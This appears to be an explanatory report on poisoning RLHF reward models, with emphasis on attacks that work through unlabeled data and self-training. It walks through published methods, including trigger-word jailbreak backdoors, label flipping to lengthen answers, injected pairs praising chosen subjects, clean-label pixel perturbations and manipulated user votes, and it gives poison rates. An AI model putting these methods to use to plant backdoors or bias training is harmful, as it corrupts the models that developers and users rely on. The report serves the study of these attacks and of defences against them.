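# Poisoning reward models through unlabeled data

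## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to poison one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answers, or picks the better of two, and developers use its output to train that system. It replaces human judges, who could never grade every answer a language model writes during training. To poison a reward model is to add or alter training data so that the model scores bad answers too high or good answers too low. An attacker could do this by tampering with the human judgments in that data, and several research groups have studied such attacks. But reward models also learn from large amounts of unlabeled data: web text, user prompts, and pairs of answers with no marked winner. It is harder to say whether an attacker who controls only unlabeled data can corrupt a reward model, and most of the evidence is indirect.

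### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents RLHF as a method for goals that are hard to specify. For example, nobody can write a rule for what makes a good reply to a worried student, but most people can read two replies and say which they prefer.

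The method starts from a language model that already follows instructions, and then takes three steps:

1. The developer collects preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt and two answers, and a person marks the better answer.
2. The developer fits a reward model to those marks, so that it predicts which answer a person would choose.
3. The language model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model toward the kind of answer that scored well.

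*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this recipe to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so there were roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. The third step used about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and only the reward model scored the answers. The team also added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a language model trained hard enough against a reward model begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

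### From scores to preferences

Most reward models connect scores to preferences through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If the two answers to a prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, then

$$P(\text{answer 1 beats answer 2}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer 1 scores 2.0 and answer 2 scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a judge will prefer answer 1. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability. As Lambert points out, only the difference between scores matters, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

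In training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer marked as the winner. If the annotator in the example chose answer 1, the penalty is 0.20 and training changes the model little. If the annotator chose answer 2, the penalty is 1.70 and training pushes on the score difference about four and a half times as hard. Labels that contradict the model therefore influence it most, which helps correct its mistakes but does harm when the label is wrong.

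Many reward models today output text instead of a bare score. *GRAM-R²* (2025) and *RRC* (2026) both divide current designs into discriminative models, which output a number, and generative models, which are language models that write their verdict. In the simplest generative design, the developer shows the model a prompt with two answers, A and B, and reads off the probability that its next word is "A". In others, the model writes a critique before naming the better answer. Lambert finds that generative models tend to score lower than discriminative ones on reward-model benchmarks, while *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says they handle unfamiliar data better. Both a scoring model and an A-or-B model give a probability that one answer beats the other, which a developer can treat as the model's confidence.

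### Why a corrupted reward model matters

A reward model grades another model's answers throughout that model's training, on tens of thousands of prompts in the case of InstructGPT. If the reward model has learned a mistaken preference, it applies that preference to every answer containing the relevant feature, whereas a language model that has learned one false answer is wrong about one question.

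How much this matters depends on how hard the training pushes. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write out the result that the third step of RLHF approximates:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(\beta \cdot r(x, y))$$

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x before this training, π_r is the probability afterwards, r is the reward, β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers, and Z_x makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the reward is in an exponent, a fixed error in an answer's score multiplies the odds of that answer. If β = 2 and a corrupted reward model scores one answer 1.5 points too high, the odds of that answer grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. An answer that would have come up 1 time in 100 after training on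 accurate scores now comes up about 17 times in 100. Real training only approximates the formula, but the error still shifts the odds in the same direction. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that where language models act as judges, small but systematic biases in scoring can grow in this way as the optimization runs.

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) directly measured how a corrupted reward model affects a language model trained against it. They flipped some of the preference labels for a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, then trained a language model against it and counted how often that model chose the answer the attacker wanted. The rate was below 1% without an attack, 93% with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped. The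 experiment covered one randomly chosen target answer in a single run, and the attacker had access to the labels. It is good evidence that corruption passes from a reward model to the model it trains, but it doesn't show how an attacker without that access would corrupt the reward model.

### The vocabulary of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning broadly as any attack during the training stage of a machine-learning system. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, and the developer then trains the model as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker also interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished, corrupted model. An attacker who controls only unlabeled data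 is limited to data poisoning.

Suppose a reward model grades shopping advice, and a vacuum-cleaner maker wants its product recommended. The maker *poisons* the reward model by getting examples into the training data that lead it to overrate praise of the vacuum. A clumsy attempt might damage the reward model's judgment overall. NIST calls this an availability attack and notes that ordinary performance measurements usually reveal it. More worrying attacks leave most of the model's behavior unchanged.

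A *targeted attack* aims to change the output on one chosen input. For example, the reward model might score the wrong answer to "Which vacuum is best for pet hair?" higher than the right one, but grade everything else as before. Fendley and colleagues use the term differently, calling an attack on a classifier targeted when the attacker wants one specific wrong label and untargeted when any wrong label will do. A preference pair has only one wrong label, so this distinction doesn't apply. NIST's definition, a change on a small number of selected inputs, is therefore the useful one for reward models.

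A *backdoor* is behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the *trigger*. A reward model with a backdoor might grade shopping advice sensibly unless an answer contains a particular odd phrase, in which case it gives that answer a high score whatever else is in it. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in deep neural networks in 2017, on image classifiers, by digitally placing stickers on stop signs in the training pictures. A targeted attack on one question helps the vacuum maker only on that question, whereas a working trigger affects any answer that contains it.

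In a *clean-label attack*, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct. The vacuum maker might contribute preference pairs in which the marked winner is the better answer and also mentions the vacuum. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but they are more realistic because the attacker does not have to control the labeling. Preference labels also have a loose standard of correctness. The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so it is not unusual for a reviewer to disagree with a label.

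The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of inputs with the trigger, on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the reward model picks the answer with the trigger phrase in 90 of 100 test pairs where that answer should lose, the rate is 90%. A report of this rate should include a baseline, because an unpoisoned reward model also gets some of those pairs wrong. It should also include the *poison rate*, which is the poisoned share of the dataset, and the unit used to measure it. One long document among a thousand short ones is about 0.1% of the documents but may be several percent of the tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

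### Where unlabeled data comes in

An annotation is a preference label from a person or another trusted labeler. Unlabeled data is training data without annotations, and a developer can use some of it by having the reward model supply the missing labels. A *pseudo-label* is a label that the model in training assigns to an unlabeled example and then trains on. For example, if the reward model rates answer A above answer B in an unlabeled pair about vacuums, the pair enters the training set with A as the winner. *Self-training* repeats this in rounds. A reward model trained on 10,000 annotated pairs might label 100,000 more and train on the combined set. The improved model would then relabel the 100,000 pairs, and the cycle would repeat. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey of the method, places it within semi-supervised learning, the wider family of techniques combining a small labeled set with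 a large unlabeled one.

Training on wrong guesses would make the reward model worse, so developers set a *confidence threshold*, the probability a pseudo-label must reach before its example is used. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) set theirs at 0.8 in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. At that threshold, the pair in the example above would be kept, because the reward model gives the winner an 82% chance, and a pair at 75% would be dropped. The filter removes pairs the model is unsure about, but it doesn't catch those where the model is confident and wrong, which an attacker would try to produce.

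Unlabeled data reaches a reward model through its base model's pretraining text, the pool of unlabeled preference pairs, and the prompts that developers collect from users.

Developers almost always initialize a reward model from a pretrained language model, called the base model. Ouyang and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 that they had already tuned on written demonstrations, removed its last layer, and trained it to output a score instead of text. GPT-3 itself was trained on a broad sample of internet text. NIST considers such scraped text a large attack surface because of its size and many sources. But pretraining is the stage furthest from the finished reward model, so anything an attacker plants there has to persist through all the later training, including training on honest annotations. Christian and colleagues found that some traits of a base model persist through preference training,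 though the traits they measured were ordinary differences between model families, not planted by an attacker.

Developers have a pool of unlabeled preference pairs only if they use self-training or a similar method. The pool is easy to fill because language models can write any number of answers to a prompt, and it can be many times larger than the annotated set. An attacker who gets prompts or answers into the pool influences the reward model much more directly than one who plants text on a web page, and the reward model then labels the pairs itself. NIST already lists targeted attacks of this form, which poison a small fraction of a semi-supervised learner's unlabeled examples and which researchers have demonstrated on image classifiers.

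User prompts enter training by two routes. The first is the reward model's training set, which for InstructGPT had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and the rest from contractors. Annotators ranked the answers to all of them, so an outsider could influence which questions the reward model learned from but not which answers they preferred. The second is the reinforcement learning step, for which customers wrote all 31,144 training prompts. These prompts determine which answers the reward model grades, but they don't change the reward model itself. They affect its successor only if the developer collects new preference pairs from the updated language model, a loop that Ouyang and colleagues describe. InstructGPT's developers also capped each user at 200 prompts, at most 0.6% of the reinforcement learning set. Prompts alone probably give an attacker the least control of the three, unless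 the developer also uses them to generate the unlabeled pairs that the reward model will label for itself.

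## How do reward models learn from data nobody has labeled?

Careful human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, put the cost of one annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At that price, annotating all 26 million pairs they trained on would have cost $2.6 million to $18 million. Unlabeled pairs are cheaper. To train on them, a developer can have the reward model or another model label them, or use a training method that doesn't need labels.

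### Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling

The method of He and colleagues, Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling, is a simple example of a reward model labeling its own data. Its main version uses a generative reward model that picks answer A or B. Training goes as follows:

1. The developer trains the model on a small labeled set, shuffling the order of the answers so that the model doesn't learn to favor a position.
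2. The model judges every pair in the unlabeled pool, and the answer it finds more probable becomes the winner.
3. The developer keeps the pairs where that probability is at least 0.8 and sets the rest aside.
4. The developer trains the model again, on the labeled set plus the pairs that passed.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, for three rounds in total. The latest model relabels the whole pool each round, so a pair that failed the threshold in round one can pass in round two, and the preferred answer in a pair can change. Retraining starts from the original language model each time, because more than one pass over the data tends to cause overfitting. Only the pseudo-labels therefore carry over from one round to the next.

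These are hard labels, so the training set records only the winner, not the model's confidence. A guess made with 81% confidence counts as much in retraining as a human annotation.

A reward model can learn from its own guesses if it trains only on the confident ones. It would learn nothing from training on all of them, which is the reason He and colleagues give for the confidence threshold. The confident guesses help because the pairs contain features besides the one that made the model confident. Suppose the model has learned from its labeled set that polite answers win. If the polite answers in the pool also tend to be better organized, retraining can teach the model to reward organization too. In the same way, it could learn to reward any other feature the polite answers happen to share.

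For their main tests, He and colleagues pooled eight public preference datasets, about 700,000 pairs, and hid most of the labels. Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, got labels for a quarter of the pairs. Llama3-8B, a larger one from Meta, got labels for a sixteenth. PairRM, which was already a reward model, got no labels. The table gives their average scores on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the model picks the better answer, so guessing gives about 50.

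| Model | Labeled pairs | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With all labels | Pseudo-labeled share of training pairs, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 56.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 87.6% |
| PairRM | 0 | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – | 100% |

In experiments by He and colleagues, self-training closed most of the gap between Llama3-8B and the version trained on every label. That version, trained on 175,000 labeled pairs without self-training, scored 83.7. Self-training therefore improved the model about as much as 131,000 extra annotations did, which explains the method's appeal. By the last round, though, the model had supplied about seven of every eight labels in its own training set.

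The improvement also carried over to a language model trained on the reward model's judgments. He and colleagues used Gemma-2B to label the same set of pairs before and after self-training, and trained a fresh language model on each set of labels. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the language model scored 1.41 without this training, 1.76 with the earlier labels and 2.29 with the later ones.

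After three rounds, Gemma-2B's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than before, especially at the high end, so the labels that passed the threshold were mostly right. But the unlabeled pairs came from the same curated datasets as the labeled ones, and nobody had tampered with them, so the results don't show how well the threshold works against an attack.

### How far unlabeled data moved PairRM

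After its original training, PairRM, a reward model with only 0.4 billion parameters, picked the better answer on 39.8% of RewardBench's safety prompts, which is worse than guessing. He et al. then ran self-training on a separate set of 990,000 unlabeled pairs. Between 153,000 and 281,000 of them passed the filter each round. PairRM's safety score rose to 84.1% after one round and 88.9% after three.

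This is a very large change for a reward model that received no new annotations. He and colleagues suspect that PairRM's original training included too little safety data and that the pool supplied more. Other scores changed less, and one of them, on the harder chat prompts, fell from 53.3 to 43.0.

PairRM's judgments on a whole category of prompts reversed, and the only new inputs were the text of the pairs and the model's own labels for them. This answers the objection that unlabeled data can only refine what a reward model has learned from annotations. However, the experiment covers one small model and wasn't an attack, and nobody chose the direction in which the scores moved. An attacker would have to control that direction, which is much harder than causing a change.

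### Learning from pairs without any labels

A reward model can also learn from unlabeled pairs before anything has labeled them. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, add a stage in which the model learns to write both answers to a prompt, one after the other. If x is the prompt and y_a and y_b are the answers, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log \pi([y_a, y_b] \mid x)$$

where π is the probability the model gives to that text. The penalty shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the two answers, and it doesn't depend on which is better. In a second stage the model learns from labeled pairs to name the winner.

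GRAM's first training stage used 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public preference collection, with the labels withheld. On RewardBench, GRAM scored 85.1, while a version of Llama 3.1 trained in the ordinary way on labeled pairs from the same collection scored 80.0. GRAM also used label smoothing, which trains the model toward 90% certainty instead of 100%, but smoothing alone raised the score only to 80.7. Most of the gain therefore depended on the unlabeled stage.

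Wang and colleagues also tested whether the subject of the unlabeled text matters. They built several reward models for judging summaries, each with the same 5,000 labeled pairs in the second stage:

- With no unlabeled stage, accuracy was 56.5%.
- With 100,000 general pairs from which they had removed anything about summarization, it was 67.4%.
- With 100,000 general pairs that included some summaries, it was 71.6%.
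- With 100,000 pairs made up only of summaries, it was 74.7%.

So the choice of unlabeled text alone changed accuracy by about seven points. Whoever picks the text therefore influences what the reward model becomes good at judging, but this result doesn't show that they could use the text to plant a particular preference. This stage also has no confidence threshold, because there are no labels to be confident about.

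### Self-training at a larger scale

*GRAM-R²* combines self-training with written reasons. Its reward model gives its reasons before stating which of two responses is better. Few datasets contain such reasons, so the developers trained a separate model, on about 40,500 pairs with human-written feedback, to justify whatever label it is given. That model wrote reasons for a million labeled pairs, which were then used for the reward model's initial training.

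Three rounds of self-training followed, each with a new batch of unlabeled examples from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of public question-and-answer sites. The reward model judged each example several times, and the majority judgment became the pseudo-label. The separate model then wrote a justification for that label. Each round started with 750,000 examples, removed badly formatted ones, and kept the 500,000 with the most confident labels. A last stage of training used the human-annotated pairs again.

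The finished model scored 85.7 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can spot small errors in well-written answers. A generative model trained on the same million labeled examples, without self-training or reasons, scored 79.2. When the developers replaced the labeled examples with 1.5 million unlabeled ones, the model still scored 82.6.

A wrong pseudo-label would enter the training set with an argument in its favor, because a model writes reasons supporting each label it receives. The checks on these arguments cover their length, their format and whether they fit the label. The developers also ran self-training only once, with an 8-billion-parameter model, and reused the resulting data to train reward models built on other language models. A mistake by the first model could therefore pass to models that never labeled anything.

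Later methods limit the influence of pseudo-labels. *PerSPL* (2026), which trains reward models on the preferences of individual users, gives the labeled pairs a fixed weight α in the training penalty and the pseudo-labeled pairs the remaining 1 − α. It also uses only labeled pairs to fit the calibration that turns scores into confidence. Like Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling, it relabels the whole pool each round and retrains from scratch.

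### Majority votes and self-rewarding models

Some methods use no labeled data. In test-time reinforcement learning, a language model answers the same question many times, and its most frequent answer serves as the pseudo-label. The model is then rewarded whenever it gives that answer. This vote replaces the reward model, and the raw data is the questions the model is being tested on. The method is risky because the most frequent answer can be wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) notes that several groups have seen training without any true labels become unstable or collapse. *TraPO* (2025) addresses this problem by adding a small set of questions with known answers, on which the model is rewarded for being correct.

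The same idea works on reward models, as Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, showed at Baidu. Their model judges each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 for answer A or +1 for answer B. The pseudo-label in round n is

$$\hat{y}^{(n)} = \operatorname{sgn}\left(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{past}}\right)$$

where s_now is the average of the eight current verdicts, s_past is the average of the pair's pseudo-labels from earlier rounds, and sgn takes the sign of the sum. Suppose five of the eight verdicts now favor A, which gives −0.25, but three of four earlier labels favored B, which gives +0.5. The sum is positive, so the label stays B. If the sum is zero, the model learns nothing from the pair in that round.

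This memory makes training more stable. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 70.9 before training and 73.5 after training with the full method. Training without the memory lowered the score to 70.4. Plain majority voting raised it only to 71.7, which Liang and colleagues attribute to pseudo-labels that grew more biased late in training. However, the memory also makes wrong labels from the early rounds harder to overturn.

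The self-trained model scored 73.5, compared with 72.5 for the model trained on human labels. The new labeling rule alone reached only 72.2, and an extra reward for explanations that resemble one another raised the score to 73.5. The method also wasn't entirely free of annotations, because Liang and colleagues used the human labels before training to remove the pairs that the model already judged correctly eight times out of eight.

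A self-rewarding model answers prompts, scores its own answers and trains on the scores. According to *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), this differs from classical pseudo-labeling because there is no fixed pool of unlabeled data. The answers and their scores change as the model changes. Only the prompts have to come from outside, which leaves an attacker less to tamper with. But a bias in the model's scoring would also change its answers, and there would be no independent judge to notice.

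### Preference sets that models write and label

In all the pseudo-label methods above, a model labels data for its own training. Developers also commonly have other models do the labeling. When the developer trusts such a model, its labels count as annotations, and an attacker would have to mislead that model instead of the reward model being trained.

Liu and colleagues' preference set mixes the two. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. Over 99% of the pairs contain text that language models wrote. Each pair already had a marked winner, so the data wasn't strictly unlabeled, but Liu and colleagues treated the marks as unverified and checked them in two stages.

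The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs. A team of fewer than 20 annotators checked some of them using search engines and language models, and a group of language models labeled more, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. The second stage covered the rest without human annotation. If the best reward model from the first stage gave the marked winner a probability above 0.5, the pair needed no new label. This threshold is much lower than the 0.8 used by He and colleagues, though here the model was confirming an existing mark. If the reward model disagreed with the mark, the group of language models decided. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, served as a further check.

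About 26 million pairs remained after filtering. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or between 80,000 and 120,000 in total, which is less than half a percent of the final set. The best reward model trained on this set had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Adding back discarded pairs, with the models' choice of winner replacing the original one, raised the score to 88.6.

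The few human labels were still essential. In a test of one round of the first stage, filtering by people improved the reward model by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, language models matched the human-verified label 75% of the time on their own and 93% of the time when guided by human-verified examples. A small number of annotations can therefore improve or degrade the labeling of millions of pairs.

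### How common is this in deployed systems?

There is good evidence that developers of openly released reward models use unlabeled data. *GRAM-R²* compares eleven recent training methods and lists four that use such data, including GRAM, *Skywork-Reward-V2* and its own. The list is a selection for comparison, not a survey of the industry, but it shows that more than one research group uses unlabeled data.

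There is much less evidence about commercial assistants. Researchers at Amazon, Baidu and Tencent co-wrote some of the papers above, which shows that large companies are interested, but doesn't show what they use in their products. None of these papers reports that a deployed assistant learned from a reward model that had labeled its own pool. Labels from a separate model have a firmer precedent in Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a language model gives the feedback on harmlessness. Liu and colleagues place it at the start of a line of work that now includes many forms of automatic labeling.

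Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their data. OpenAI reported the number and sources of InstructGPT's prompts. Liu and colleagues describe their sources, the size of their annotation team and what the labels cost. They also mention InternLM2-Reward, a family of open reward models whose developers have not released the 2.4 million preference pairs used to train them. Outsiders can download such a model but can't check who or what labeled its data.

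All this doesn't establish that self-training is a standard part of deployed systems. There is much better evidence that models write and label a large share of public preference data, and that reward models share much of that data. Of the 20 top models on RewardBench when Liu and colleagues examined it, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Bad labels in a popular dataset could therefore reach many reward models, including those whose developers never use self-training.

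## What can an attacker do without writing a label?

An attacker who can't write labels can still influence which text a reward model learns from and which answers it scores. The table compares direct access to the annotations with the three ways of doing this.

| Entry point | What the attacker writes | What the attacker probably knows | Most plausible goal | Who assigns the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
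| Annotations (for comparison) | Labels, and sometimes prompts or answers | The pairs they label, sometimes the whole dataset | Any of the goals below | The attacker |
| Pretraining text | Web pages and other documents | The usual sources of such text, but not the later preference data | A general tilt of values, or a backdoor | Annotators or the reward model, much later |
| Unlabeled pairs | A prompt and one or both answers | Public preference data and base models, but not the reward model's current parameters | One chosen comparison, or a backdoor | The reward model in training, or another model |
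| User prompts | Prompts only | How the deployed model answers, but not how the reward model scores | A backdoor in the language model, or plain degradation | The reward model, or annotators if the developer collects rankings |

An attacker who tries to win one chosen comparison is carrying out a targeted attack. NIST calls an attempt to degrade the model's overall performance an availability attack. An attacker can also change what the reward model favors across many questions. For example, the vacuum-cleaner maker might want the reward model to give more weight to suction power than to price, which would favor its product without naming it.

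Wu and colleagues distinguish between an attacker's knowledge of the model's design and knowledge of its training data. An outsider may know something about both, because many reward models start from public base models and train on the same public preference data. The reward model's current parameters are harder to find out, and they matter most when the reward model assigns the labels.

### Attacks on annotations

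Most published attacks on preference training let the attacker set labels, so they are the natural baseline for attacks that don't. The early ones, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are small and old by today's standards, so their results are better evidence of how such attacks work than of what they would achieve now.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a malicious annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They simulated this on about 42,500 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, the reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the secret word fell from 75% to 44%, slightly worse than guessing. With 4% poisoned, it fell to about 30%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not drop much even with 10% poisoned,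 so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor.

An annotator who can't change the prompts must choose carefully which labels to flip. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu et al., 2023) introduces RankPoison, a method that makes a language model write longer answers, which cost more where providers charge by length. It finds pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred, drops those whose reversal would most affect a clean reward model, and flips the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length. With 5% of the labels flipped, 73% of the final model's answers were longer than those of a model trained on clean data, compared with 57% when the same number of candidate pairs were flipped at random. The reward model's accuracy at distinguishing safe answers from harmful ones fell by only one percentage point.

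In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds complete new pairs. A language model wrote answers that resembled the original winners but praised or criticized a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. After 2,000 pairs (4.6%) were added to an Anthropic dataset, the reward model preferred the attacker's answer to the original winner 88% of the time, up from 22%. On a larger dataset built from Reddit posts, adding 3,500 pairs (1%) raised the rate from 65% to 90%. The unpoisoned model already favored the attacker's answers there, so the attack accounts for only part of the 90%.

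Wu and colleagues used the lowest poison rate, promoting a chosen answer with nearly 100% success by flipping 0.3% of the labels. Their attacker could search the dataset for the most useful labels to flip, and some of their best methods simply picked the pairs most similar to the target.

### From the reward model to the language model

Corrupting the reward model is often easier than getting the backdoor into the language model trained with it. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the pairs before the backdoor reliably reached the final language model, ten times as many as they needed to corrupt the reward model. The attacker can't choose the answers in the reinforcement learning step, and the reward model can only reinforce a harmful answer if the language model writes one. Baumgärtner and colleagues had the same problem. They succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, and estimated that an attacker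 who poisons only the reward model needs a language model that already mentions the subject in the desired tone more than 5.3% of the time.

Both groups had also put poisoned examples into supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the language model learns from written answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stages separately and together on newer models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Poisoned fine-tuning data planted a backdoor, but later training with a clean reward model suppressed it almost completely. Poisoning up to 5% of the reward model's pairs, with clean fine-tuning data, also had almost no effect on the final model. Poisoning both stages succeeded in the larger models but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

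This conflicts with Rando and Tramèr, who report that their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. The two groups used the same preference dataset but different language models and measures of harm, which may explain the disagreement. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, testing one training stage alone can make an attack look harmless when it would work in combination with poisoning at another stage. An attacker who controls pretraining text might supply one of the two parts, but Sanderson and colleagues left that combination to future work.

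They also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave an attack success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the fine-tuning examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests gave 100%. The second attack needed far fewer poisoned examples than the percentages suggest, because there were only 4,500 refusal examples, and 0.5% of them is about 22.

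### How few labels are enough?

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) works out the minimum number of preference labels an attacker must flip to achieve a given effect. In its basic case, a fixed network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Each preference pair pushes the weights along the difference between its two answers' features, so the pair's text determines the line along which the weights move, and the label determines which way they move along it.

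Only the total push matters, so different sets of flips can produce the same reward model. Let θ_O be the list of honest labels, θ_A the labels after some known attack, and Φ the table of feature differences. Another set of changes ζ has the same effect as the known attack whenever

$$\Phi\,\zeta = \Phi\,(\theta_A - \theta_O)$$

The attacker can then search for the smallest ζ that satisfies this condition. If length were the only feature, flipping one pair whose answers differ by 200 words would have the same effect as flipping two pairs whose answers differ by 100.

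Kusaka and colleagues' method reduced the number of flips only modestly in practice. They started from RankPoison attacks that flipped 5% of the labels, and trained the language models with DPO. The method removed 8% to 13% of the flips on a dataset of 74,000 pairs, and 20% to 30% on one of 161,000 pairs, where the attack also became weaker. The attacker still had to flip roughly 3.5% to 4.6% of the labels in these two datasets. The method removed no flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, because it requires more pairs than features. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) treats flips against DPO as a similar geometric problem, and proves that under some conditions no attacker with a limited number of flips can succeed.

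### Pairs with correct labels

An attacker can succeed even with honest annotators by writing preference pairs that do damage when labeled correctly. Jian and Yang (2026) demonstrated this in *DPOison-VL* on models that take both images and text as input. Their attacker contributes pairs about images, with sensible answers and correct labels, but alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In one task, the attacker wants the trained model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden while still recognizing pictures of Biden.

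The attacker computes the alterations from the model's starting parameters, which are public. Let g_p be the gradient of the training penalty on the poisoned pairs, meaning the direction in which changing the parameters increases that penalty fastest. Let g_t be the same kind of gradient for the model's preference for the correct answer over the attacker's answer on the target images. The attacker adjusts the pixels to make these two directions as similar as possible, by maximizing

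$$\Gamma = \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert g_p \rVert}$$

When Γ is high, a training step that lowers the penalty on the poisoned pairs also lowers the preference for the correct answer on the target images. The attack success rate reached 98% with 2% of the data poisoned.

Jian and Yang attacked DPO, not a reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as most reward models, but computes the score from the language model's own probabilities. A similar attack on a reward model that takes images as input is therefore plausible. Text is harder to alter unnoticed, because a reader can see every changed word.

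Some of the pairs in *Best-of-Venom* come close to a clean-label attack in plain text. At least half of the added pairs compare an attacker's answer with one that people had rejected. The attacker's answer was often better, and an unpoisoned reward model agreed with the attacker's label on 80% of these pairs in the Reddit data and 58% in the Anthropic data. Many of the labels were arguably right, although Jian and Yang class this attack among those that corrupt the labels. The experiment used the attacker's labels throughout, but an attacker could have left these pairs unlabeled and often still got the desired winner.

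### Votes from ordinary users

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the developer trains on these votes, each vote is an annotation, and any user can supply one. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who chooses the prompt and the vote while the model writes the answer. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false one.

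In the main experiment, the attacker poisoned 200 of 2,000 training examples with claims about an imaginary animal called a wag. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the examples using KTO, a method that trains a language model directly on positive and negative votes. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?". With DPO instead of KTO, the reported figure was only 11%.

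The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For false claims, it went back to its original answers even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after the standard attack with 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact.

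The attacker in this experiment wrote labels, and there was no separate reward model, so it isn't an attack through unlabeled data. But it shows what an attacker loses by not writing the answers. When Hillel and colleagues put the poisoned answers directly into the training set, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones.

### Prompts alone

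The attackers in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) are ordinary users who don't vote but whose prompts reach the reinforcement learning step. They want to plant a backdoor in the language model that makes it more toxic whenever a prompt contains a chosen trigger word, such as a politician's name.

The attack depends on toxic answers that the reward model fails to recognize as toxic and so scores highly. Chen and colleagues used two methods to find prompts that lead to such answers. The first selects existing prompts by testing them on GPT-2, an older language model, with a stand-in reward model. The second generates a string of characters that makes the language model repeat a toxic sentence from the prompt. During training, the language model receives high scores for these answers and learns to associate the trigger word with toxic text.

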